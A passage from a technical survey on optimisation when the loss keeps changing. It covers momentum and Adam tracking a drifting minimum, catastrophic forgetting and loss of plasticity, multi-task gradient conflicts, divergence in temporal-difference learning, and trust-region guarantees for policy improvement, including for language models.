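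The case for momentum is clearer when the minimiser stays put and the gradients keep a consistent direction over the steps that still contribute to the velocity. The tracking bound then has no drift term, and at the largest step size it permits, the noise floor is proportional to σ²(1 − β). More momentum lowers this floor but slows the approach to the minimiser. If changes are rare and abrupt, an engineer can also keep momentum and discard the velocity after each change. Sahu, Hogan and Wells suggest doing this when new gradients disagree with the stored velocity for several steps in a row, but they do not prove that the rule works.

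Their single-run bound for plain SGD replaces the constant Δ with a weighted sum of the squares of the minimiser's actual past movements. Each movement's weight shrinks by a fraction ημ/2 per step, so older movements affect the bound less. With η = 0.1 and μ = 1, a movement keeps 5% of its weight after about 60 steps. With momentum, the weights also depend on β, and the drift and noise terms are multiplied by extra powers of 1/(1 − β).

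Adam averages past gradients, as momentum does, and divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients. *Adapt or Forget* (Sahu, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) bounds Adam's tracking error and shows that each of these running averages adds separately to the bound. Adam's bound can be smaller than SGD's when noise dominates, but outdated averages can make it larger when drift dominates. Comparing upper bounds does not prove that one method tracks better, but in experiments on least squares and three non-convex problems, including a small neural network, SGD did track better under strong drift and Adam under strong noise.

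Adam adds a small constant ε to its estimate of gradient size to avoid dividing by zero. Practitioners had already found that increasing ε stabilises training after a change of task, and the bound suggests a possible reason. According to Sahu and colleagues, a larger ε makes the steps less sensitive to errors in the estimate. It also makes the steps smaller, so the parameters may take longer to reach the new minimum.

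## Training on one context after another, from 1989

When a filter tracks a drifting minimum, the minimum's old positions no longer matter, but a network that learns to add 1 and then to add 2 should keep both skills. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on these two tasks in 1989, and *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports their results. The network first learned 17 sums such as 4 + 1 and 1 + 7, then started on 17 sums such as 4 + 2 and 2 + 7. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to 0% by the fifteenth.

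People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list also forget some of the first list, but gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's sudden loss catastrophic interference, and it is now usually called catastrophic forgetting. A score of zero on the old items can overstate the loss, since some networks that fail every old item relearn them very quickly. French attributes the loss to overlap, in which the same weights store the old sums and the new ones, so changing them for one set also affects the other.

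### The inner product of two gradients

Write F_A and F_B for the losses on two contexts, or on two whole tasks. A small gradient step on A changes B's loss as it would change any fixed reference loss:

F_B(x − η∇F_A(x)) ≈ F_B(x) − η∇F_A(x)·∇F_B(x).

A small step on A lowers the loss on B if the inner product of the two gradients is positive, and raises it if the product is negative. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) defines transfer and interference between two training examples by this product. If two contexts share no parameters, the product is zero and training on one cannot affect the other.

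The rule also covers distributional shift, where a model trains on one distribution, A, and is then used on another, B. Each small step lowers the training loss, but the change in F_B depends on the inner product, which can be positive or negative and can't be computed without data from B. A falling training loss therefore doesn't guarantee any improvement on B.

The sign of the product matters in language models too. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) tested models on a set of questions, trained them on the ones they got wrong, and retested them on the ones they got right. Most of the forgetting occurred on known questions whose gradients pointed strongly against those of the new material. How the data are split also affects whether gradients conflict. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025), they conflicted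 when successive phases held different pairs of digits or different groups of airlines, but tended not to when the phases were successive periods of time.

Once a model has fully learned B, ∇F_B is zero and so is the inner product. Training on A can still raise F_B because F_B is curved. If training moves the parameters by Δ in total, F_B rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F_B. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares a quadratic prediction of this kind with the actual rise in a language model's pretraining loss after fine-tuning. The prediction was close for small fine-tuning learning rates but increasingly overestimated the rise at larger ones.

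### Closer to the solution, with a higher loss

A linear model with two parameters, x, predicts x·z for an input z. Context A has the input (1, 0), context B has the input (−1, 2), and the right answer is 1 for both. The parameters x = (1, 1) fit both exactly, so switching between the contexts is a covariate shift. The loss is half the squared error.

At x = (0, 0) both losses are 0.5. The gradients are (−1, 0) for A and (1, −2) for B, with an inner product of −1. A step on A with η = 0.1 should therefore raise B's loss by about 0.1. The actual rise is 0.105, and the extra 0.005 comes from curvature. Training on each context in turn until its loss reaches zero gives:

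| Just trained on | x | Loss on A | Loss on B | Distance to (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.414 |
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.08 | 0 | 0.447 |
| A | (1, 0.8) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.2 |

Training on A quadruples B's loss and doubles the average of the two, even though it moves the parameters closer to the shared solution. B's loss depends only on the part of the parameter error that lies along B's input. At the start, the error is (−1, −1), which is nearly at right angles to B's input, (−1, 2). After training on A, the error is (0, −1), which is shorter but lines up much better with B's input.

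Training on B then undoes some of what the model had learned about A and raises A's loss from 0 to 0.08. But from here on, each turn of training on A or B multiplies the parameters' distance from the shared solution, (1, 1), by 0.447, the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. If the contexts keep alternating, the parameters converge to that solution and both losses go to zero.

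### What the order of tasks can do

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analyse any number of regression tasks that share an exact solution x*. Each task has fewer independent data points than the model has parameters, so many parameter settings fit it. Gradient descent, run to convergence, finds the one nearest to its starting point, which means it projects the parameters onto the current task's set of solutions. The distance to x* never grows, whatever the order of the tasks. The same is true of plain gradient descent on any convex losses that share a minimiser.

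The loss on earlier tasks can still rise, and for some task orders the model forgets nearly everything. Suppose that every input has length 1 and turns by 0.9 degrees from one task to the next. Each projection leaves the error, the vector from x* to the parameters, at right angles to the current input, so the error turns with the inputs and loses little length. After a hundred turns it points exactly along the first input. Training on the first task had brought its squared error to zero, but that error is now 98% of the squared distance between the parameters and x* just after that training. Evron and colleagues place most of the tasks close to the first and the last one almost at right angles to them. With this arrangement, as the number of tasks grows, the average squared error on all the tasks the model has trained on approaches the worst value possible for an untrained model.

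The error on past tasks shrinks toward zero when the tasks keep repeating. If T tasks return in a fixed cycle, the average squared error on past tasks is at most T²/√k after k rounds of training, when inputs and x* have length at most 1. If each task is drawn at random, the expected error is at most 9(d − r)/k, where d is the number of parameters and r is the average number of independent directions that a task constrains. Evron and colleagues suspected that the dependence on d was unnecessary. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) gives a bound without it, 10R²‖x*‖²/k, where R limits the size of the data. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) also gives a bound for random orders without repeats.

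Whether similar tasks cause less forgetting depends on how often they repeat. When a model trains once on each of two tasks with a single angle between them, forgetting is worst at 45 degrees and absent at 0 and 90. After twenty rounds of the same two tasks, the worst angle is about 13 degrees, because each projection between nearly identical tasks removes little of the remaining error.

The guarantees weaken beyond linear regression. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (2025) studies linear classifiers that train on tasks in a cycle. It gives an upper bound on the joint loss, and this bound falls from one cycle to the next, but it also gives an example in which the loss itself rises partway through a cycle. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) extends the projection picture to a class of deep networks trained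 with very weak regularisation. These networks generally have curved solution sets, though, and projecting onto a curved set can move the parameters away from a shared solution.

### When no parameters fit every context

Evron and colleagues leave open the case in which the tasks have no shared solution. An older literature on linear equations covers part of it. In 1937 Stefan Kaczmarz published a method that projects onto the solutions of one equation after another, which is the same procedure as fully fitting one task after another. Tanabe proved in 1971 that if the equations contradict each other and arrive in a fixed cycle, the parameters also settle into a cycle. *Single Projection Kaczmarz Extended Algorithms* (2015) explains that the parameters cannot settle at the least-squares compromise because they satisfy the latest equation exactly after each projection, while the compromise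 generally satisfies none of the equations.

The two evaluators who want x = 1 and x = −1 are an example of this. Their cycle shrinks towards 0 as the steps get smaller. More generally, Censor, Eggermont and Gordon proved in 1983 that the points of such a cycle approach a weighted least-squares solution as the steps become very small, according to *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems* (2018).

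Training in a random order stops the parameters from cycling regularly, but they keep moving. They approach only a ball of fixed radius around the solution, according to *An Accelerated Randomized Kaczmarz Algorithm* (2013). *Extending Meshulam's result on the boundedness of orbits of relaxed projections* (2026) plots 3,000 projections for 15 contradictory equations in ten unknowns, and the path covers the region more densely when the order is random than when it is fixed.

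### Directions that help every context

An algorithm with information about several contexts can look for a step that does not increase the loss on any of them. One approach stores gradient directions from earlier contexts and removes the part of each new gradient that lies along them. In the regression example, after training on A this leaves only the second parameter free to move, and training on B then leads straight to (1, 1). After that, neither parameter could move to fit a third context. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) lists this loss of capacity as a drawback of the approach, along with the loss of transfer between contexts that could have helped each other. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) shows that in a deep network, projection removes only first-order forgetting.

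If data from all contexts are available at every step, the algorithm can compare their current gradients. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) starts from the average gradient g₀. It considers all directions within a distance c‖g₀‖ of −g₀, where c is between 0 and 1, and chooses the one that makes the smallest improvement in any context as large as possible.

At x = (0, 0) in the example, the average gradient is (0, −1). A plain step on the average loss goes in the direction (0, 1), which lowers B's loss at a rate of 2 and leaves A's loss unchanged. With c = 0.5, the conflict-averse direction is (0.5, 1). It lowers A's loss at a rate of 0.5 and B's at a rate of 1.5, so both losses fall, and their average falls as fast as with the plain step.

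Such a direction does not always exist. A point is Pareto critical if no direction has a negative slope for every loss. This happens exactly when some weighted average of the gradients is zero, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. For the two evaluators, every x from −1 to 1 is Pareto critical, because moving closer to one evaluator's optimum means moving away from the other's. An algorithm that never increases either loss will stop when it reaches this interval. Starting from 3, it stops at 1, where A's loss is at its minimum and B's loss is 2.

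The conflict-averse method avoids this arbitrary choice by continuing towards 0, the minimum of the average loss, but it raises A's loss on the way. If the losses are not convex, a Pareto-critical point may be a poor compromise, since every loss can be lower at another point further away. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) notes that methods of this kind guarantee only Pareto-critical points in that case.

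Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, apply the idea to language models that learn from human comparisons on conflicting criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The user gives each criterion a weight. The original correction can shift a large model too far towards a criterion with a low weight, so they cap each criterion's share of the correction at the weight the user gave it. For step sizes up to 1/L, where L is now the smoothness constant of the weighted loss F_w, the descent lemma guarantees that an exact-gradient step lowers F_w by at least

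(η/2)(1 − c²)‖∇F_w(x_t)‖².

With c = 0.5, this is 25% less than plain gradient descent on F_w can guarantee with the same step size. The correction may still find better trade-offs, as it did in the paper's experiments on summarisation and safety. But the guarantee of steady improvement applies only to the weighted total, so any one criterion can get worse. The proof also requires the criteria and weights to stay fixed, so it doesn't cover evaluators who change their standards during training.

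### Forgetting less by training on one's own answers

Companies usually adapt a language model to a new task in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce answers from another source. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

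They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. After each run they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks. Because any method forgets less if it learns less, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach. With reinforcement learning, old skills stayed nearly constant as the new one improved. With supervised fine-tuning, old skills declined, most sharply in the mathematics experiment, where even small gains in the new skill came with large losses in the old ones.

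The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task's inputs. To test this with little compute, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different labellings were equally correct. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about a second task, recognising clothes. Supervised training on the correct labelling closest to the original network's outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depended on which of the many correct solutions the network learned. In the language models the curve explained 71% of the variation, so the divergence is a useful but imperfect warning sign.

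Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning often includes an explicit penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. Removing it made little difference in most of their comparisons, and the experiments in *RL's Razor* did not use one, so the penalty seems unlikely to explain the advantage. Lai and colleagues attribute the advantage to the wrong answers that reinforcement learning makes less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods with and without such negative examples, and found that training on the model's own current answers, rather than the negative examples, reduced forgetting.

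A simulation in *Retaining by Doing* suggests when reinforcement learning should lose its advantage over supervised fine-tuning in retaining an old task. If the model is a single bell curve that has to move to a new task, the stand-in for supervised fine-tuning loses 0.64 of its overlap with the old task, and the stand-in for reinforcement learning loses 0.70. If the model has two bell curves, one of them already covering the old task, the supervised method takes probability from the old curve and loses 0.12 of the overlap. The reinforcement learning method moves the other curve and leaves the old one almost intact. The advantage depends on the model having some behaviour that the old task doesn't need and that it can adapt to the new one, which is plausible for a large language model and less so for a small specialised one.

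Full reinforcement learning may not be necessary. Chen, Razin and colleagues got much of its benefit from supervised training on answers that the model generated afresh at the start of each pass through the data. Answers generated once, by the original model, were not enough. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixes the model's own answers to old tasks into the training data for new ones. In the hardest test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost an average of 13.93 points on earlier tasks without replay, 2.29 with a replay budget of 1%, and 0.65 with 10%. Replaying low-scoring answers did worse than ordinary replay of the old training data, so the quality of the answers also matters.

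### Networks that stop learning

Long training on changing tasks can also make a network worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) built a long series of equally hard tasks from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network learned to tell two kinds of object apart by making 250 passes through 1,200 training images, and was then tested on 200 new ones. The next task used a different pair, and old tasks never returned, so forgetting them could not lower the score.

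A well-tuned network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear model, or worse. A preprint of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89% to 77%. In a second experiment, on the image collection CIFAR-100, the network kept all its old data and received five new classes at a time. Earlier training helped at first, but by the time all 100 classes were available, the network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on the same data.

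Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, it did worse after each change. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. Although the task was fixed, the data kept changing because the robot's behaviour did.

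The weights in these networks had grown, and many units had become inactive or redundant. The descent lemma still applies, but the decrease it guarantees is proportional to the squared gradient. In a common type of network, a unit whose output is zero for every input passes no gradient to the weights that feed it, so gradient descent cannot make it active again. The guarantee can therefore hold while the network learns almost nothing.

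Penalising large weights helped in many of the experiments. Dohare and colleagues got their best results with continual backpropagation, which occasionally replaces the least-used units with new random ones. It measures a unit's use by a running average of its activity times the size of its outgoing weights. A new unit starts with outgoing weights of zero, so adding it does not change the output, and the algorithm protects it from replacement until it has had time to learn. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units.

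Language models lose plasticity too, though slowly. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained eight models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters, on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) for each language. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. The two smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle. A model with 83 million parameters improved until the seventh cycle, and the largest improved by more than 1.5% before it began to decline.

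They fitted the number of language blocks before the decline as 1.3 × 10⁻⁵·P^0.83, where P is the number of parameters outside the embedding table. Making a model ten times larger therefore increases the number of blocks before the decline less than sevenfold. For a billion parameters, the formula gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, but this is an extrapolation to three times the size of the largest model they tested.

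Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a fixed mixture of all eight languages. After 475 billion tokens of the mixture, the one with 27 million parameters had become worse at learning Vietnamese than it was at its first test. When the languages took turns, this happened after 320 billion tokens. The first test came after 5 billion tokens in one case and 40 billion in the other, so the difference between 320 and 475 billion does not measure how much the changing loss contributed. Large weights, inactive units and abnormal attention patterns became more common in some of the models, but none of these changes consistently matched the decline in plasticity.

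## Divergence and guaranteed improvement in reinforcement learning, from 1995

In reinforcement learning, the loss can keep changing even when the task stays the same, because the learner produces its own training data and often its own training targets. The learner moves between states, such as positions in a board game, by taking actions, such as moves, and receives a numerical reward after each action. Its policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. The return is the sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1. Training should raise J(π), the policy's expected return, so a monotone guarantee here means that J never falls.

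The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. A learner could estimate it by playing to the end many times and averaging the returns, but this is slow and noisy. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates the estimate after a single step. If the step leads from s to s′ with reward r, the target for the value of s is r plus γ times the current estimate for s′. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the target for one estimate depends on another estimate.

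### A target that moves with the parameters

Write V_w(s) for the estimated value of s with parameters w. TD learning takes a gradient step on

½(r + γV_w(s′) − V_w(s))²,

but it treats the target r + γV_w(s′) as a constant, although the target also depends on w. Each update is therefore an ordinary gradient step on a loss with a frozen target, and the next update faces a different target. In general, no single fixed function has these updates as its gradients.

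Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, built a two-state example in which bootstrapping fails. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The model has one parameter, w, and estimates the two values as w and 2w, which is exactly right when w = 0. The original example refits both states in every round, while the lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* use a simpler version that updates only from state 1.

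In the simpler version the target is 2γw and the error is (2γ − 1)w, so a step of size η gives

w_{t+1} = (1 + η(2γ − 1))w_t.

With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, w grows by 8% at every step. Starting from w = 1, one update looks like this:

| Moment | w | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 | 1.8 | 0.320 |
| After the update, old target | 1.08 | 1.8 | 0.259 |
| After the update, new target | 1.08 | 1.944 | 0.373 |

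The step reduces the loss against the frozen target by 19%, as the descent lemma guarantees. Then the target moves, and the loss ends up 17% higher than before the step. The target always moves 1.8 times as far as w, so the gap between them keeps growing. Smaller steps only slow the growth. With η = 0.1, w doubles about every 9 updates, and with η = 0.01, about every 87. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls the correct answer, w = 0, a "repelling equilibrium". The updates leave w at 0 if it starts there, but push it away from 0 if it starts anywhere else. If γ is below ½, the target moves less than w, and w converges to 0.

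Updates from state 2 shrink w instead. The estimate there is 2w and the target is 2γw, so an update multiplies w by 1 − 4η(1 − γ), which is 0.96 here. Two updates from state 2 are enough to undo one from state 1. A learner that follows the process passes through state 1 once and then stays in state 2, so w shrinks to zero. If both states get equally many updates and the steps are small, w grows whenever γ exceeds 5/6. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's complete refit of both states has the same threshold, because it multiplies w by 6γ/5.

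### Baird's counterexample

Whether TD learning diverges can thus depend on how often each state gets an update. Learning is on-policy if the data come from the policy whose values the learner is estimating, and off-policy if they come from a different one. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) had already shown that off-policy learning can diverge in a complete problem. Baird's original problem had six states, and the lecture slides work through a version with seven.

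In that version, the policy under evaluation always moves to state 7, but the data come from a policy that visits all seven states equally often. Every reward is zero and γ is 0.99. The estimated value is 2w_i + w_8 for each state i from 1 to 6, and w_7 + 2w_8 for state 7. The model has eight parameters for seven states, so many different parameter settings represent the true values exactly.

All the parameters start at 1 except w_7, which starts at 10. States 1 to 6 then have an estimated value of 3, state 7 has 12, and the target for every state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. The error is 8.88 for each of the first six states and −0.12 for state 7. Correcting the six large errors raises w_8, which counts double in the value of state 7. After one update, averaged over all seven states with a step size of 0.01, the target has risen to 12.03 and the six errors have grown to 8.90. The parameters eventually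 diverge, and according to the slides, this happens for any positive step size. The calculation involves no random sampling, no choice of actions and no neural network. Convergence is guaranteed if each state is instead updated in proportion to how often the policy being evaluated visits it.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto later named the dangerous combination the deadly triad, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The triad is bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation, in which states share parameters instead of each having its own entry in a table. For linear models, any two are safe together. The survey explains that TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing itself in the early 1990s, succeeded where Baird's example failed because it was on-policy, although it used bootstrapping and function approximation.

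Deep Q-learning combines all three, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. It uses a neural network, bootstrapped targets, and stored experience from earlier versions of the policy. It also uses its value estimates to choose actions, so a change in the estimates changes the policy, which adds another source of instability. *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* lists simple problems in which methods of this kind either diverge or swing between the best and worst possible policies.

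### Slowing the target down

Baird's remedy was to differentiate the target as well as the estimate. In the two-state example, this is gradient descent on the fixed loss ½(2γ − 1)²w², so the descent lemma applies again. With the numbers above, each step multiplies w by 0.936. However, when the model cannot represent the true values exactly, this method generally converges to a different answer from TD learning. Later algorithms called gradient TD methods also solved the divergence on Baird's example, according to *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (Yao, 2023).

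Deep Q-learning instead relies on a target network, a second copy of the parameters that computes the targets and stays frozen for many updates at a time. In the two-state example, suppose the learner refreshes this copy every k updates. Over each such period, w grows by a factor of

1.8 − 0.8 × 0.9^k.

For k = 10 the factor is 1.52, compared with 2.16 for ten ordinary TD updates. The target network slows the divergence, but the factor is above 1 for every k.

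*Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) proves that a target network with a well-chosen refresh rate can guarantee convergence under certain regularity conditions, even with off-policy data and a non-linear model. The two-state example must violate those conditions, since no refresh rate makes it converge. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) adds a penalty on large parameters and proves convergence for several linear methods that would otherwise diverge. If the learner in the example fully minimizes its loss on each frozen target, with a penalty of ½λw² added, each period multiplies w by 1.8/(1 + λ), so w converges once λ exceeds 0.8. The penalty doesn't shift the solution here because the right answer is zero. In other problems, it pulls the estimates away from the solution that TD learning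 would have without it.

### When a new policy is sure to be better

None of these results about value estimates guarantees a better policy. Such a guarantee is possible, however, because J, the measure of success, is a fixed function of the policy as long as the environment and the rewards stay fixed, even though the data change whenever the policy does.

The guarantee starts from the advantage, A_π(s,a). This is the gain in expected return from taking action a once in state s and then following π, compared with following π from the start. Sham Kakade and John Langford used the following identity in 2002 to compare an old policy π with a new policy π̃:

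J(π̃) = J(π) + Σ_s ρ_π̃(s) Σ_a π̃(a|s)A_π(s,a).

Here ρ_π̃(s) is the expected number of visits to s under the new policy, with later visits discounted. If the new policy's average advantage is at least zero in every state, J cannot fall. With a neural network this is hard to ensure, because a change that helps in one state can hurt in another. In that case, whether J rises depends on how often the new policy visits each state, which the learner cannot measure before running that policy.

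The usual solution is to replace ρ_π̃ with ρ_π, how often the old policy visits each state, which can be estimated from existing data. This gives the surrogate, L_π(π̃), which is wrong to the extent that the new policy visits different states.

For example, a robot can stay outside a building, which ends the run with a return of 0, or go in. Inside, walking earns 1 point and running loses 1. A single parameter θ is the probability of the bold choice in both places, so J(θ) = θ(1 − 2θ). At θ = 0.1 the return is 0.08, and the surrogate for other values of θ is

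0.08 + 0.6(θ − 0.1).

The surrogate's slope is correct at θ = 0.1. But the surrogate predicts a return of 0.32 at θ = 0.5, where the true return is 0, and 0.62 at θ = 1, where the true return is −1. The old policy entered the building in only one run out of ten, so the surrogate gives too little weight to what happens inside.

The surrogate's error is exactly 2(θ − 0.1)². It arises only when the robot both goes in more often and behaves differently once it is there. Each of these changes is proportional to the step, so the error is proportional to the step squared. The predicted gain is proportional to the step itself, so it exceeds the error when the step is small enough.

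Kakade and Langford turned this argument into an algorithm called conservative policy iteration. It first finds a policy π′ that maximises the surrogate, and then follows π′ with probability α and the old policy with probability 1 − α. In a slightly simplified form, their bound is

J(π_new) ≥ L_π(π_new) − 2γε′α²/(1 − γ)²,

where ε′ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of π′. The new policy has to remain a mixture of this kind, which is awkward for a neural network.

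Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any pair of policies. They replaced α with a measure of how different the policies are, the largest KL divergence between their action probabilities in any state:

J(π̃) ≥ L_π(π̃) − C·KL_max(π, π̃), with C = 4γA_max/(1 − γ)².

A_max is the largest absolute advantage. The right-hand side equals J(π) when π̃ = π, since the divergence is then zero. Its maximum is therefore at least J(π), and the true return of the policy that maximises it is at least as high. Gradient descent with η = 1/L similarly minimises an upper bound that equals the loss at the current parameters.

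*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for tasks without discounting that can be used in the robot example. For two decisions and returns between −1 and 1, the bound on the surrogate's error is 4(θ − 0.1)², twice the actual error. Maximising the surrogate minus this bound moves θ from 0.1 to 0.175. The guaranteed return is at least 0.1025, and the actual return is 0.114. Repeating the procedure moves θ to 0.2125 and on towards the best value, 0.25, halving the remaining distance each time. The return rises at every step, even though the robot's data keep changing.

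### What the practical algorithms give up

The penalty is usually too severe to use. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is 39,600, and Schulman and colleagues note that such a constant makes the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead maximises the surrogate while limiting the KL divergence to a chosen value δ, which defines a trust region. It also replaces the largest divergence in any state with the average over visited states, and exact advantages with estimates from samples. Each change removes a condition of the proof. TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk in simulation, and to play Atari games from images. Schulman and colleagues observed, but did not prove, that it "tends to give monotonic improvement".

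Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, proved a bound based on the average divergence. It implies that a single TRPO step can lower J by at most

√(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this limit is about 1,400. But the identity above already limits the fall to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100. Achiam's limit is tighter only if δ is below about 0.00005.

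Achiam also proposed an algorithm whose returns provably never decrease. It maximises the surrogate minus a penalty proportional to the average divergence. But the surrogate's gain is at most proportional to the same divergence, and for any γ above ½ the penalty is larger than any possible gain. An exact version of the algorithm would therefore keep the policy it started with.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the 2017 algorithm used to train the simulated robot that lost plasticity, drops the explicit constraint. For each sampled action, it computes the ratio r between the action's new and old probabilities. If the action turned out better than expected, the objective stops increasing once r rises above 1 + ε, where ε is now a small number such as 0.2. If the action turned out worse, the objective stops increasing once r falls below 1 − ε. This clipping removes the incentive to move a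 sampled action's probability any further, but it does not force the whole policy to stay in a trust region.

Qi and colleagues explain the gap with total variation, the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It equals half the average of |r − 1| over the old policy's actions, but PPO checks only the one action it sampled. When the actions are a language model's tokens, this check can be too strict or too loose. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, far outside the limit, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. If a common token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is about 0.81, inside the limit, although 19% has moved.

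### Long answers without discounting

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and each action adds one token. The reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete. Discounting would reduce the reward for a correct answer that followed longer reasoning, so practitioners set γ = 1.

The classical guarantee permits no updates at γ = 1, because C contains 1/(1 − γ)². Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) state this as a theorem in *Fibration Policy Optimization*. The region in which TRPO's proof permits updates has a radius, in total variation, of (1 − γ)/(8γ), which is 0.0013 at γ = 0.99, 0.00013 at γ = 0.999 and zero at γ = 1. They still use trust regions for language models, but treat the radius as a setting to tune, and they show how PPO and related methods follow from relaxing the original constraint. The original guarantee does not cover the larger radius.

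Since every answer has a finite length, a bound can use the number of tokens, T, in place of 1/(1 − γ). Qi and colleagues prove that the surrogate's error is at most 2ξT(T − 1)D², where ξ is the largest absolute reward and D is the largest total variation at any token. This bound grows with T² because a change to an early token alters the context of every later one, and the possible errors add up over all positions.

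Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the classical error bound for a typical reasoning task with a reward between 0 and 1, an answer of 4,096 tokens, and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at every token. The bound is 1,677, although the return cannot change by more than 1. With the same divergence, the bound falls below 1 only for answers of up to 100 tokens.

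Qi and colleagues also give a bound without T², in which the penalty is 4ξ times the total variation summed over the tokens of an average answer. The surrogate's predicted gain is at most 2ξ times the same sum, so this bound can limit how much worse an update makes the model, but it can never show that the update makes the model better.

### When the sampling and training systems disagree

Companies usually train language models with two programs, one that generates answers quickly and another that computes gradients. Li, Liu and colleagues describe how the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters, because computers round the results of additions and the programs add numbers in different orders. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, a tiny rounding difference can select a different sub-network.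 A token might then have a probability of 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. In large systems, the answers may also come from parameters that are several updates old. Training is therefore slightly off-policy from the start.

They derive several tighter bounds on the surrogate's error. For the 4,096-token example, they assume that the total variation is at most 0.005 at any token and 0.05 between the distributions of whole answers:

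| Bound | Growth with length | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, using KL divergence | T² | 1,677 |
| Classical, using total variation | T² | 839 |
| Limits how far contexts have shifted at each position | T^1.5 | 24.7 |
| Uses the difference between whole answers | T | 4.1 |

At these settings, the theorem guarantees improvement only if the surrogate's predicted gain is above 4.1, and no real gain can exceed 1. The bound is not useful here, although the paper describes its guarantees as non-vacuous and 4.1 is about 400 times smaller than 1,677. Shorter answers or closer agreement between the programs would make the bound useful.

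All these bounds except the last depend on the largest divergence at any single token in a way that averages cannot control, and even the last contains it as a factor. Trust Region Masking therefore discards a whole answer if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a limit. Dropping only that token would change the gradient but leave the two policies just as far apart. PPO's clipping also doesn't limit the ratio when a token in a badly scored answer has a much higher probability in the training program than in the sampling program, which can produce a huge gradient.

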